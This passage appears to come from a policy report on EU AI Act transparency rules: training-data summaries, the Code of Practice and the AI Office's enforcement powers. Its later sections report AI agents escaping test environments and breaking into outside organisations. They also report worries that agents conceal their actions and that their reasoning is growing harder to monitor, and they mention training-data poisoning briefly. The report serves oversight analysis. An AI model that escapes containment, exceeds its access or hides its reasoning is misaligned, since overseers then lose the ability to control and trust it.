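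The public will also wait longer for information about existing systems, because public authorities have until 2030 to bring older systems into compliance. If Amsterdam had kept the corrected Smart Check running from 2023 without significant changes to its design, it could have investigated people flagged by the model for seven years before it had to submit an impact assessment to the authority or publish an entry in the EU database.

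## Public summaries of the data used to train general-purpose models

Article 53(1)(d) of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training, but the Act gives the public no right to a program's source code. The summary requirement also covers models that companies release under open-source licences, which are exempt from some of the Act's other documentation duties.

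Under Recital 107, the summary should help copyright holders and others with legitimate interests to enforce their rights. It should be comprehensive without being technically detailed, and it must take account of trade secrets. These aims conflict, since an author wants to know whether a company copied her book and the company often prefers not to disclose this. The compromise is a mandatory form, set out in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

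### The template, part by part

| Part of the form | What the provider must state |
|---|---|
| 1. General information | Provider, model and date of release in the EU; types of data (text, images, audio, video), each in one of three size bands; languages; latest date of collection |
| 2.1 Public datasets | Name and link for each "large" dataset; a general description of the others |
| 2.2 Private datasets | Whether it licensed data from rightsholders; names of other private datasets, but only if they are publicly known |
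| 2.3 Scraped data | Names, purpose and behaviour of its crawlers (programs that copy web pages automatically); the period; the types of site; the most important domain names |
| 2.4 User data | Whether it trained on conversations with the model or on data from its other services, and which services |
| 2.5 Synthetic data | Which AI models generated training data |
| 2.6 Other sources | A description, for instance of scanned books or examples written by hired experts |
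| 3.1 Copyright opt-outs | How it respected the wishes of rightsholders who do not want their works used |
| 3.2 Illegal content | In general terms, how it removed material such as child sexual abuse images |

The size bands are wide. For text, they are less than 1 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The amount of text used to train two models in the middle band could differ by a factor of 10,000.

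A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the provider used. If a provider trains on 10 trillion tokens of public text, it has to name only datasets of more than 300 billion tokens. A collection of 200,000 pirated novels, at 130,000 tokens each, contains 26 billion tokens, so the provider could describe it in general terms without naming it, even though it is the dataset that novelists most want to find.

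For scraped data, the provider must list the top 10% of domain names, ranked by how much content it took from each. A provider that scraped two million domains must list 200,000 of them, so a writer whose website ranks 300,000th will not find it on the list. Small and medium-sized companies may stop at 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. The European Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they used an unlisted site, but providers can refuse.

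An exception in EU copyright law lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, unless the rightsholder has opted out. Website owners usually opt out in robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should not visit. In the summary's part on opt-outs, providers must describe which opt-out signals they respected, including in datasets others compiled.

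### What providers may leave out, and when older models must comply

Providers do not have to list individual works, the proportions in which they mixed their sources, or the publishers that sold them licences. The European Commission reasons that the publishers already know about their own contracts. Providers can also leave out text that a chatbot looks up while answering a question, unless they use it to train the model.

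An earlier plan by the AI Office (2025) would have required providers to give the total size of the data from each kind of source and to name private datasets that made up more than 5% of their category. In the final version, providers give only one size band for each type of data, added up across all sources, and do not have to name private datasets that are not publicly known.

The provider of a new model must publish the summary online by the day the model reaches the EU market. If the provider trains the model further on data that change the summary's content, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish a summary. If they can no longer find some of the information, or could find it only with disproportionate effort, they may leave it out but must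 explain why.

The AI Office can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It checks whether a provider has filled in the form for the public summary properly, but not whether a given book was in the training data.

### GPT-5.5 and Apertus compared

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) describes a commercial model. The Swiss model Apertus comes from public research institutions that release its weights and training data. Its makers describe version 1.5 in the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026). Both documents date from July 2026 and use the same form:

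| Field | GPT-5.5 | Apertus v1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | 17 trillion tokens |
| Latest data | "Some data" from no later than February 2026 | 28 April 2026 |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl, without the version | 18 datasets, with links and licences |
| Licensed data | Neither yes nor no, but "Other", a box that OpenAI added | None |
| Other private datasets | Yes, without names | None |
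| Crawlers | GPTBot, from about 2018 to December 2025 | Yes, without name or period |
| Domain names | Types of site only | None |
| User data | Conversations in ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings | None |
| Synthetic data | From GPT-5.4 and other models, some of them from third parties and unnamed | Yes, without naming a model |
| Opt-outs | Instructions to GPTBot in robots.txt | Instructions to common AI crawlers, also applied to pages collected since 2013 |
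| Illegal content | Measures that "may include" keyword rules and automated filters | A filter for toxic text, trained on public data |

OpenAI answers the question on domain names with categories, including academic and patent repositories, government resources, document-sharing services and "region-specific portals". This is hard to reconcile with the form, where providers are asked for a list and "example.com" is given as a model entry. The European Commission also promises rightsholders a list of the top 10% of domains in its *General FAQ*. OpenAI could point to the explanatory notice, however, where the Commission describes the answer as a "summarised narrative".

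Suppose a novelist who publishes short stories on her own website wants to know whether either model learned from them. OpenAI says it used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages released in regular instalments. She could look up her site in the archive, but OpenAI doesn't say which instalments it used, so she cannot tell whether they contained her stories. OpenAI also names its crawler, so she can search her server's records for its visits and block it in future.

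Blocking GPTBot may not affect data it has already collected. OpenAI introduced the crawler publicly in August 2023, so site owners could not have named it in a robots.txt file before then, yet the crawled data go back to about 2018. OpenAI states that it applies opt-outs to public datasets where the signals are available. For its own crawling, it describes how the crawler behaves when it visits a site but does not say what happens to copies made earlier.

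With Apertus, the novelist can follow the links to the text datasets and search for her web address. The developers used a list of opt-outs from January 2025. If she opted out before then, they should have removed her stories even from pages collected years earlier. An opt-out in March 2025 was probably too late for the older pages. A photographer has less protection, because for two image datasets the developers checked only the sites already on that list. CSCS (2026), the Swiss national supercomputing centre, reports that respecting opt-outs removed 8% of the English data and 4% of the other data for Apertus, so the loss of training data was modest.

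The licences in the Apertus summary should not reassure her too much, because the people who compiled a web dataset can license their compilation but not her stories. The summary is detailed enough for readers to notice problems. For example, the developers write that they excluded "share-alike" licences, but they list a speech dataset that is partly under such a licence. They say that they used only the compliant parts of two other datasets, but do not say this about the speech dataset.

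A privacy authority would look first at user data. OpenAI answered "no" to whether it had trained GPT-5.5 on conversations with that model, and "yes" to whether it had used data from its other services, namely ChatGPT and Codex. The first answer may be literally correct, because there were no conversations with GPT-5.5 before it existed, but it is misleading on its own. The authority learns from the answers which products to ask about, but it would have to use its own powers under the GDPR to find out how many conversations OpenAI used and how many users had objected.

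For Apertus, the authority could do some of the checking itself by downloading the datasets, applying the developers' published filter and counting the email addresses and phone numbers that remain. It might also ask about the audio recordings, since a voice can identify a person and the developers mention removing personal information only from text and images.

The European Commission also hopes summaries will help companies that build on a model to judge how diverse its data are. Tamsel, the fictional maker of the hiring tool, wanted to know whether its language model had learned from hiring advice critical of career breaks. If that model were GPT-5.5, Tamsel would learn that the training data included "general web content", but would still have to test the finished tool.

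### A lawsuit that lacked this evidence

Like Company, a Hungarian press publisher, sued Google over the chatbot Gemini, and the Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice whether training a language model on press articles is lawful. The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), published on 3 November, does not bind the judges but advises them not to answer that question. Szpunar, an independent adviser to the Court, considers the questions on training hypothetical because nothing supports the assumption that Google trained its Gemini models on this publisher's articles.

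A list of scraped domains could supply such support if it included the publisher's sites. But the case reached the Court in 2025, and models on the market before August of that year need no summary until August 2027. Szpunar does consider the questions about articles that the chatbot retrieved to answer users. The form lets providers omit this use of data, but the publisher can observe it by asking the chatbot about its articles.

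### How researchers grade the summaries

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) turns the form into 242 questions. Some measure transparency, meaning how clearly, completely, consistently and correctly the provider answered. Others measure usefulness, meaning whether readers can find the information, understand it and act on it. Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, and Gahntz works at Mozilla.

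A satisfactory answer gets 1 point, a partial one 0.5 and an unsatisfactory one 0. As Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) explain in *Methodology*, each question also has a weight from 1 to 25, according to how much a missing answer would matter. The score is the weighted total as a percentage of the maximum:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{w_1s_1 + w_2s_2 + \dots + w_ns_n}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n}$$

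Here *s* is the number of points for a question and *w* is its weight. If a section had two questions, with weights of 25 and 1, a provider that answered only the first would score 96%, and one that answered only the second would score 4%. The score excludes questions that do not apply. An A+ requires at least 95%, an A 90%, a B+ 80%, a C+ 60%, a C 50% and a D+ 40%.

In January 2026 the researchers found only five documents to grade, none of them from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI:

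| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (first version) | 92.90%, A | 97.14%, A+ |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct, from the Polish project SpeakLeash | 88.02%, B+ | 71.11%, C+ |
| Bria 3.2, an image generator | 86.97%, B+ | 94.74%, A |
| SmolLM3-3B, from Hugging Face | 82.50%, B+ | 86.01%, B+ |
| Phi-4, from Microsoft | 33.30%, D | 24.54%, F |

Microsoft had not labelled its document as a summary under the Act, so the low grade may be unfair. When asked about public data, the company answered that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Bria reported that it trained only on licensed data. The form requires little information about such data, so a high grade does not necessarily mean that a reader learns much.

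The grades measure how well a provider filled in the form, not whether the answers are true. The researchers assume that an answer is correct unless the document contradicts itself. They chose the weights themselves, and they counted optional fields as mandatory to reward companies that volunteer information. One researcher scored each summary and another checked the scores, which is a weaker safeguard than having two people grade independently.

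The lab's weighting of sections can produce odd results. AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gave the second Apertus summary, graded in August, 54.24% for transparency and 60.99% for usefulness. Its *GPT-5.5* (2026) gave an earlier version of OpenAI's summary 67.59% and 47.52%. OpenAI scored higher on transparency even though it had named one dataset and the Apertus team had named eighteen. The Apertus team had ticked "yes" for crawlers without giving details, and the published scores imply that this section accounted for about two-fifths of the available transparency points. The team had also not named the model behind its synthetic data, but the lab gave that section full marks. By December the lab's list showed a B+ and an A+ for the Apertus model, with no reason given for the change.

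These oddities matter less for the broad pattern in the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*. As of December 2026, the lab had found 80 summaries and graded 64. Only four got at least an A for both transparency and usefulness: two from the French company Pleias, one from OpenLLM France, and the first Apertus summary. All three developers build open models. The summaries for OpenAI's language models got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, while most of Anthropic's and all of Meta's got C and D+. Google's and Mistral's got a slightly better grade for usefulness, a C. Of the 64 graded summaries, 27 got a D+ or worse for usefulness.

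The lab also lists 46 models that appear to need a summary but for which it found none. Google made 14 of them and Anthropic six. This list is preliminary, because a single summary may lawfully cover several versions of a model. For instance, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. Luna's summary might also cover Sol if Sol is based on Luna and was trained on no further data, but outsiders cannot tell whether that is the case.

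The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes the problems behind the grades. As of 7 August, no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, and most of those using Common Crawl had not stated which version. Some had hidden their summaries so well that the researchers found them by accident. xAI's section on illegal content did not mention removing child sexual abuse material. The other faults would matter much less to authors if the providers had listed the domains they crawled.

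The 2025 edition of the *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which Alexander Wan, Kevin Klyman and colleagues published that December, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, including data, computing power and the effects of their models on society. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40, partly because of new indicators and newly included companies. Training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 points each. IBM came first with 95, yet the lab in Dublin lists four IBM models without the summary that rightsholders are supposed to look for.

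### Trade secrets, lawsuits and poisoned data

Developers have reasons to disclose little about their training data. Choosing and cleaning data accounts for a large part of the difference in quality between models, and a competitor could save months of experiments by copying a good selection. Apertus is a weak counterexample, because its makers do not depend on selling access to it.

The usual reply is that the law already takes trade secrecy into account. Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency*, published while the template was being prepared, argued that trade secrets deserve due consideration but "not an absolute deference". The European Commission then decided how much detail to require in each field of the template, and did not ask for the proportions of the data mix, which are probably the most valuable secret. A provider therefore cannot justify omitting the domain list simply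 by citing secrecy, because the Commission had already weighed that interest when it asked for the list.

xAI tested the argument in court. A California law known as AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data since 1 January 2026. In *xAI v. Bonta*, named after the state's attorney general, the company argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation and forces it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He accepted that details about datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had not shown that it had any dataset, or any way of cleaning data, that set it apart from its competitors.

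That ruling was preliminary and made under US constitutional law, so it doesn't settle the question in Europe. But it shows that the trade-secret argument is harder to make when a company has to name the secret it would lose. xAI has published EU summaries for at least two of its Grok models, which received transparency grades of C and C+. Either xAI could fill in most of the form without revealing trade secrets, or it left out the details that would have revealed them.

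Fear of lawsuits probably matters more. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Naming a source can give a plaintiff the evidence that Like Company lacked, and the lab in Dublin noticed in August that no summary mentioned any of the data sources in current lawsuits. This fear is a weak reason for secrecy, because the purpose of the summary under recital 107 is to help people enforce their rights. It is still understandable, since honest providers may face lawsuits that vague ones avoid, and only consistent enforcement can remove that disadvantage.

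The third concern is security. Someone who knows which websites a developer uses can poison the training data by planting harmful text or images on them. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a large public image dataset by buying expired web domains for $60. But that dataset included the exact address of every image. An attacker would learn much less from a list of large domains, and the cheap, abandoned sites an attacker could buy are unlikely to be among the largest 10%.

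### Why the data were chosen

The researcher Orr objects that listing a dataset's contents hides why its developers chose them. Even a perfect list would leave out the developers' goals, their standards for good text, and what they rejected. Two developers could list the same sources and train very different models if, for example, one kept only pages that resemble encyclopaedia articles and so lost much of what people write in dialects or on forums.

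The form does little to meet this objection. It covers measures against illegal content but expressly excludes "data selection practices", such as choosing data to make the model more capable. The Apertus team voluntarily fills part of this gap by explaining that it emphasised legal, medical and scientific texts and by publishing the filters it used to judge quality. OpenAI writes that it filtered its data "for quality and safety", which could describe almost any selection. California's law goes a little further than the EU form here because it requires developers to describe how their datasets serve the system's purpose.

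Orr's point matters most to researchers and to companies like Tamsel, who want to understand how a model came to behave as it does. It matters less to the novelist, who only needs to know whether her stories are in the data, so the right remedy for her is a summary that actually lists the contents.

### The AI Office's requests

The AI Office began to use its enforcement powers within weeks of receiving them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the Office's first formal requests to 24 August 2026. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules, and some developers of the most advanced models received separate questions about safety. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told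 Euractiv that the copyright requests went to companies that had published no summary or had not answered earlier informal questions.

If that description is complete, a company that had published a vague summary and replied to the informal questions may have received no request. Starting with companies that had done nothing is a sensible use of limited staff, but it leaves open whether the AI Office will accept an answer such as "region-specific portals" where the form asks for domain names. That question affects far more rightsholders, because the vague summaries cover some of the most widely used models.

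No fine or decision over a summary had become public by early December, and the lab in Dublin still described the investigation as under way. The lab had found 80 summaries, up from 39 on 7 August. MiniMax was the only Chinese company that had published one in August, but by December Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek had done so too. The requests may have contributed to the increase, but some of the new documents cover old Microsoft models that do not need a summary until August 2027. The newer summaries are not necessarily better. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra got the same grades, C+ and D+, as its summary for GPT-5.5.

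## Frontier models and the AI Office's power to demand information

The maker of a general-purpose model must document much more than the summary of training data it publishes. The AI Office can demand all the rest, companies that build on the model receive some of it, and the public has a right to very little of it.

### Documentation for the AI Office and for customers

Under Article 53(1)(a), a provider must keep technical documentation of its model and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. The contents listed in Annex XI include the model's architecture and number of parameters, the training method, the reasons for the main design choices, where the data came from and how the provider cleaned them, the amount of computation, and the energy consumption, which the provider may estimate.

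Under Article 53(1)(b), companies that want to build the model into their own systems are entitled to a shorter set of facts, listed in Annex XII. Tamsel, for example, would learn which tasks the model is meant for, which uses the supplier forbids, how long an input can be, and what kinds of data the supplier trained it on.

Annex XII does not mention test results. Tamsel could still ask for them, because the article itself requires the supplier to give customers enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations well. A tendency to rate women's CVs lower is surely a limitation. But the supplier could answer that it never tested the model on CVs, which may well be true.

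Providers of free and open-source models do not have to produce either set of documents if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. This exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

### When a model carries systemic risk

The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. For a language model, a common estimate of the number of operations *C* is:

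$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is just over the threshold. A model half that size, trained on the same data, is below it.

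A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model is less dangerous than crossing the threshold implies. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example after an alert from the Scientific Panel, independent experts who advise the AI Office. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that a simple majority of the panel can issue such an alert.

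The training-compute threshold is convenient because a developer knows its computing budget before training starts. But the threshold doesn't measure what a model can do. Better training methods can produce a more dangerous model with fewer operations, so the AI Office cannot rely on the threshold alone.

Article 55 also requires providers of these models to test them, including by attacking them on purpose; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay; and protect the models and the computers they run on. These systemic risks include help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

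### The Code of Practice

The Act doesn't specify what a good risk assessment looks like. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies much of the detail. It has chapters on transparency and copyright, and a third on safety and security that applies only to models with systemic risk.

Signing the Code is voluntary. The Act lets providers rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance with Articles 53 and 55 until harmonised standards exist, but it reserves the presumption of compliance for those standards. Martino Lena (2026) therefore slightly overstates the effect of signing in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, which says that it creates this presumption. The Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

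The transparency chapter contains a model documentation form, which shows whether each item is meant for the AI Office, national authorities or customers. For example, the AI Office can obtain the number of parameters to two significant figures, while a customer gets only a broad range. Signatories promise to answer customers within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances.

The safety and security chapter requires two main documents. The first, the safety framework, describes how a company will find, measure and limit the risks of its models, and how much risk it will accept. It must also name who is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of this part of the Code, lists four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Dividing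 these responsibilities makes it harder for a manager who wants to release a model to be the only person certifying its safety.

The second document, the model report, applies the framework to one model. It must contain the results of the risk assessment and explain why the provider considered the remaining risk acceptable. The Code normally requires outside evaluators too, but lets a provider do without them if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the provider searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception depends on who counts as qualified. The AI Office held a workshop on this question and published the results in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

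Most of this material can stay unpublished:

| Document | AI Office | Companies building on the model | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex XI) | On request | No | Voluntary |
| Information for customers (Annex XII) | On request | Yes | Voluntary |
| Safety framework | Within five business days of completion | No | Summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Model report | By the time of release, with a short extension in some cases | No | Summary, on the same condition |
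| Report of a serious incident | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No | No |

The last three rows describe what signatories have promised. Even in the summaries, signatories may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

More than two dozen companies signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The first list of signatories included no major Chinese developer.

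Meta refused to sign the voluntary Code, but it is still bound by Articles 53 and 55 and must show in some other way that it complies. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes that the AI Office now expects companies either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters by other means. If so, the Code is now the standard even for companies that rejected it.

### From questions to fines

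Since August 2026, the Commission, acting mostly through the AI Office, has been able to investigate breaches, order corrections and impose fines (Tech Policy Press, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand the documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance | The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the possible fines |
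| 92 | Evaluate the model itself, if necessary with access to source code, and appoint independent experts to help | The information received is insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating systemic risk |
| 93 | Request that a provider comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | To request risk reduction, it needs a serious and substantiated concern from an evaluation |
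| 101 | Fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider acted intentionally or negligently, and had a chance to respond |

Suppose a provider's model crosses the threshold, and the provider reports that it failed every test of hacking skill. The AI Office asks for the test records under Article 91 and finds that the provider gave the model only one attempt at each task. The Office could then rerun the tests itself under Article 92, allowing fifty attempts at each task. If the model succeeds often enough to cause serious concern, the Commission could request better safeguards under Article 93 and fine the provider if it ignores the request.

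The Commission can skip steps. A warning from the Scientific Panel can lead directly to an evaluation. Before using any of the first three powers, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers a commitment to reduce a systemic risk during talks about corrective measures, the Commission can make it binding and close the matter.

The maximum fine for giving the AI Office a false answer is the same as for the breach the answer hides. For a developer with a turnover of €40 billion, it is €1.2 billion. The rule for high-risk systems is less strict, with a lower maximum fine for a false answer than for the breach.

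To use these powers, the AI Office needs staff who can judge the answers it receives. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, 40 of the office's employees worked on AI safety before the powers took effect. Huang (2026) reports in Chinese on the Taiwanese site Yam News that the EU added 38 enforcement staff on 31 July. Even with these additions, the team is small for checking the work of several of the world's largest technology companies.

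### The first requests

The AI Office's first formal requests, dated 24 August 2026, were titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler writes that they were less simple than the title suggests, and that the office's supervision had been very cooperative until then. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission's safety questions covered how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

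She did not name the recipients, and said some providers had received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. This makes it hard for outsiders to know what the lack of a request means. A company that received none may have answered all the Commission's questions in private months earlier, or may have talked to officials often without telling them much.

If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine the company for not answering, Euractiv reports.

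### Questions about the summer's incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped their testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. At the end of the month, Anthropic announced that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Neither company had intended these breaches.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body separate from the EU's Scientific Panel, assesses the first incident in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). It concludes that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, but it is more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. If so, a stronger barrier around the test would address only part of the problem.

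The German news agency dpa-AFX reported on 9 October in *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the cyberattacks. According to Euronews, as relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies had given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin adds that Virkkunen told the EU's Scientific Panel the same day that the requests partly concerned whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

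The panel then helped write further questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the two companies had to report all instances in which models breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and how they had changed their risk assessment and security as a result. Full reporting matters because the public knows only about incidents that someone chose to disclose or happened to discover.

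According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This matters for Article 55 because many developers look for dangerous behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. If that reasoning reveals less than it used to, a safety framework that relies on it may describe a safeguard that no longer works well.

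Huang reports that by 25 November, OpenAI and Anthropic had each received and answered two requests. The second set of answers arrived on 24 November. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, declined to say how many incidents they described.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly to open that month or in January. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced any. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission told Bloomberg it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. It has not found either company in breach of the Act.

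### Does the Act cover an escape from an internal test?

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of AI models before they reach the market, so the Commission's power over the summer's incidents is open to dispute. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made this point early.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays two opposing views from Euronews on whether the Act covers AI that escapes from a test. Barry Scannell, a partner at law firm William Fry, said that the Act very clearly doesn't apply to development and testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent that escapes from a test as having been put into service. An unnamed Commission official replied that the AI Office will not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and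 affects the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face as an example because the incident also affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison may help the companies more than the Commission. Governments regulate virus laboratories under rules written for laboratories, whereas the Act expressly excludes development. The official's test is also hard to find in the text. A provider's duties for a general-purpose model depend on whether it places the model on the EU market, not on whether the model has effects there.

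The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial outside the laboratory to gather data on a system used for its intended purpose. The agents' accidental break-in reached the real world, but it does not fit that definition well.

The Commission has a better argument in Article 55(1)(b), which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. The word "development" would add little if the duty covered nothing before the sale. In non-binding guidelines of July 2025, the Commission already treated a model's lifecycle as starting with its main training run. By signing the Code, OpenAI and Anthropic had also promised to evaluate models at set points during development. Consistent with this argument, Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure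 of risk assessment.

But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research or prototyping before release. The argument is therefore strongest for a model that was already on the market or reached it later, and weakest for one that was never released. On that reading, a developer that kept its most capable model for internal use would have fewer duties than one that sold it, although an internal model can also escape.

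Fines may also be open to objection because the break-ins happened before 2 August 2026, when the power to impose fines began, and EU law generally forbids retroactive penalties. The Commission could avoid this objection by examining what the companies did afterwards, such as whether they corrected a risk assessment that the incident had proved wrong.

OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act, according to Euractiv. This suggests that the company thought the Act might apply, though a cautious company may report an incident without conceding that it has to.

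The Commission has a stronger legal basis for asking about the escapes than for fining a company over them. Article 91 lets it request any information it needs to assess compliance, and how a company contains its models during tests is evidence of how well it protects the models it sells. A company that gave a misleading answer could face a fine even if a court later found that the escape broke no rule.

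Scannell said that the law never envisaged agents escaping during tests, but Virkkunen maintains that the existing rules are perfectly adequate for rogue agents, as The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports. The wording of Article 55 gives her some support, but a clear amendment would be safer than waiting for a court to decide what "development" covers.

### Relying on developers' own definitions

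Even where the Act clearly applies, the AI Office judges companies largely by criteria the companies wrote themselves. Martino Lena argues that the Code makes providers justify some decisions but lets them define which decisions matter, so value judgements can pass as technical methods.

Her clearest example comes from the system card (a safety document) that OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task in a test of its abilities, OpenAI assumed it could have done the task and counted the refusal as a success. Suppose a model faces 100 such tasks, completes 30, fails 20 and refuses 50. OpenAI's method gives it 80%. Counting refusals as failures gives 30%, and leaving them out gives 60%.

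OpenAI's choice is the cautious one for a safety test, and the company disclosed it. But if another developer counted refusals as failures and reported 30%, an official who saw only the two percentages would wrongly conclude that its model was much less dangerous.

In a second example, the same system card reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI released the model anyway and relied mainly on its alignment, meaning its tendency to behave as the developers intend. More tests could measure how much harder monitoring had become, but deciding how much deterioration is acceptable would still require a judgment.

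Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points at which developers have to make such judgements. Each company would state what it decided at each point and why, without the office prescribing the answer. This would take fairly little effort and would let officials compare companies and ask why one differs from the rest. However, officials still would not know whether the answers are true.

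Three civil society groups have written an open letter to EU leaders, with supporters including the AI researcher Stuart Russell. Uuk reports that the letter objects to the reliance on providers' self-declarations and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results. Computing power determines whether a model crosses the 10²⁵ threshold. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has gone further and proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

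The Act lets the AI Office verify many claims through its own evaluations, but these test only the model the Office receives and can't reveal an incident that a company has kept quiet. The EU's Scientific Panel told Virkkunen that many incidents may go unreported, according to Euronews as relayed by Bot Mutiny. A complete answer to the Commission's question about containment breaches therefore depends on companies keeping good records and on the threat of a fine for leaving something out. Employees can also help by using the whistleblower channel that the AI Office has opened.

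There is still a good case for private dialogue. A developer may show officials a weakness in its defences before repairing it, which it could not safely do in public. Publishing every safety framework in full would show thieves which defences to attack. Officials can also ask follow-up questions in a day instead of drafting a formal request, and a company may fix a problem faster if it does not have to protect its reputation first.

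These reasons justify keeping methods of attack and defence secret, but not leaving dialogue without a formal record. The voluntary documents from OpenAI and Anthropic were insufficient, and only a formal request exposed the companies to a fine for an incomplete answer. These reasons also don't justify withholding the number of incidents from the public, since that number, like the error rates of a hiring tool, reveals nothing a thief or a competitor could use.

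## Chatbots and generated media: telling people that AI is involved

The AI Office does not publish most of what it learns about frontier models, but Article 50 of the Act requires that people be told directly when they are talking to an AI system or seeing what one has produced. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, sixteen months before the first duties for high-risk systems take effect.

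Under Article 50, people learn that AI was involved, but not how the system reached its output. If a shop's chatbot refuses a refund, the customer must be told that she is dealing with a chatbot. Article 50 doesn't entitle her to the reasons for the refusal, so she would have to seek them under other laws, such as the GDPR.

| Paragraph | Who owes the duty | Duty | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
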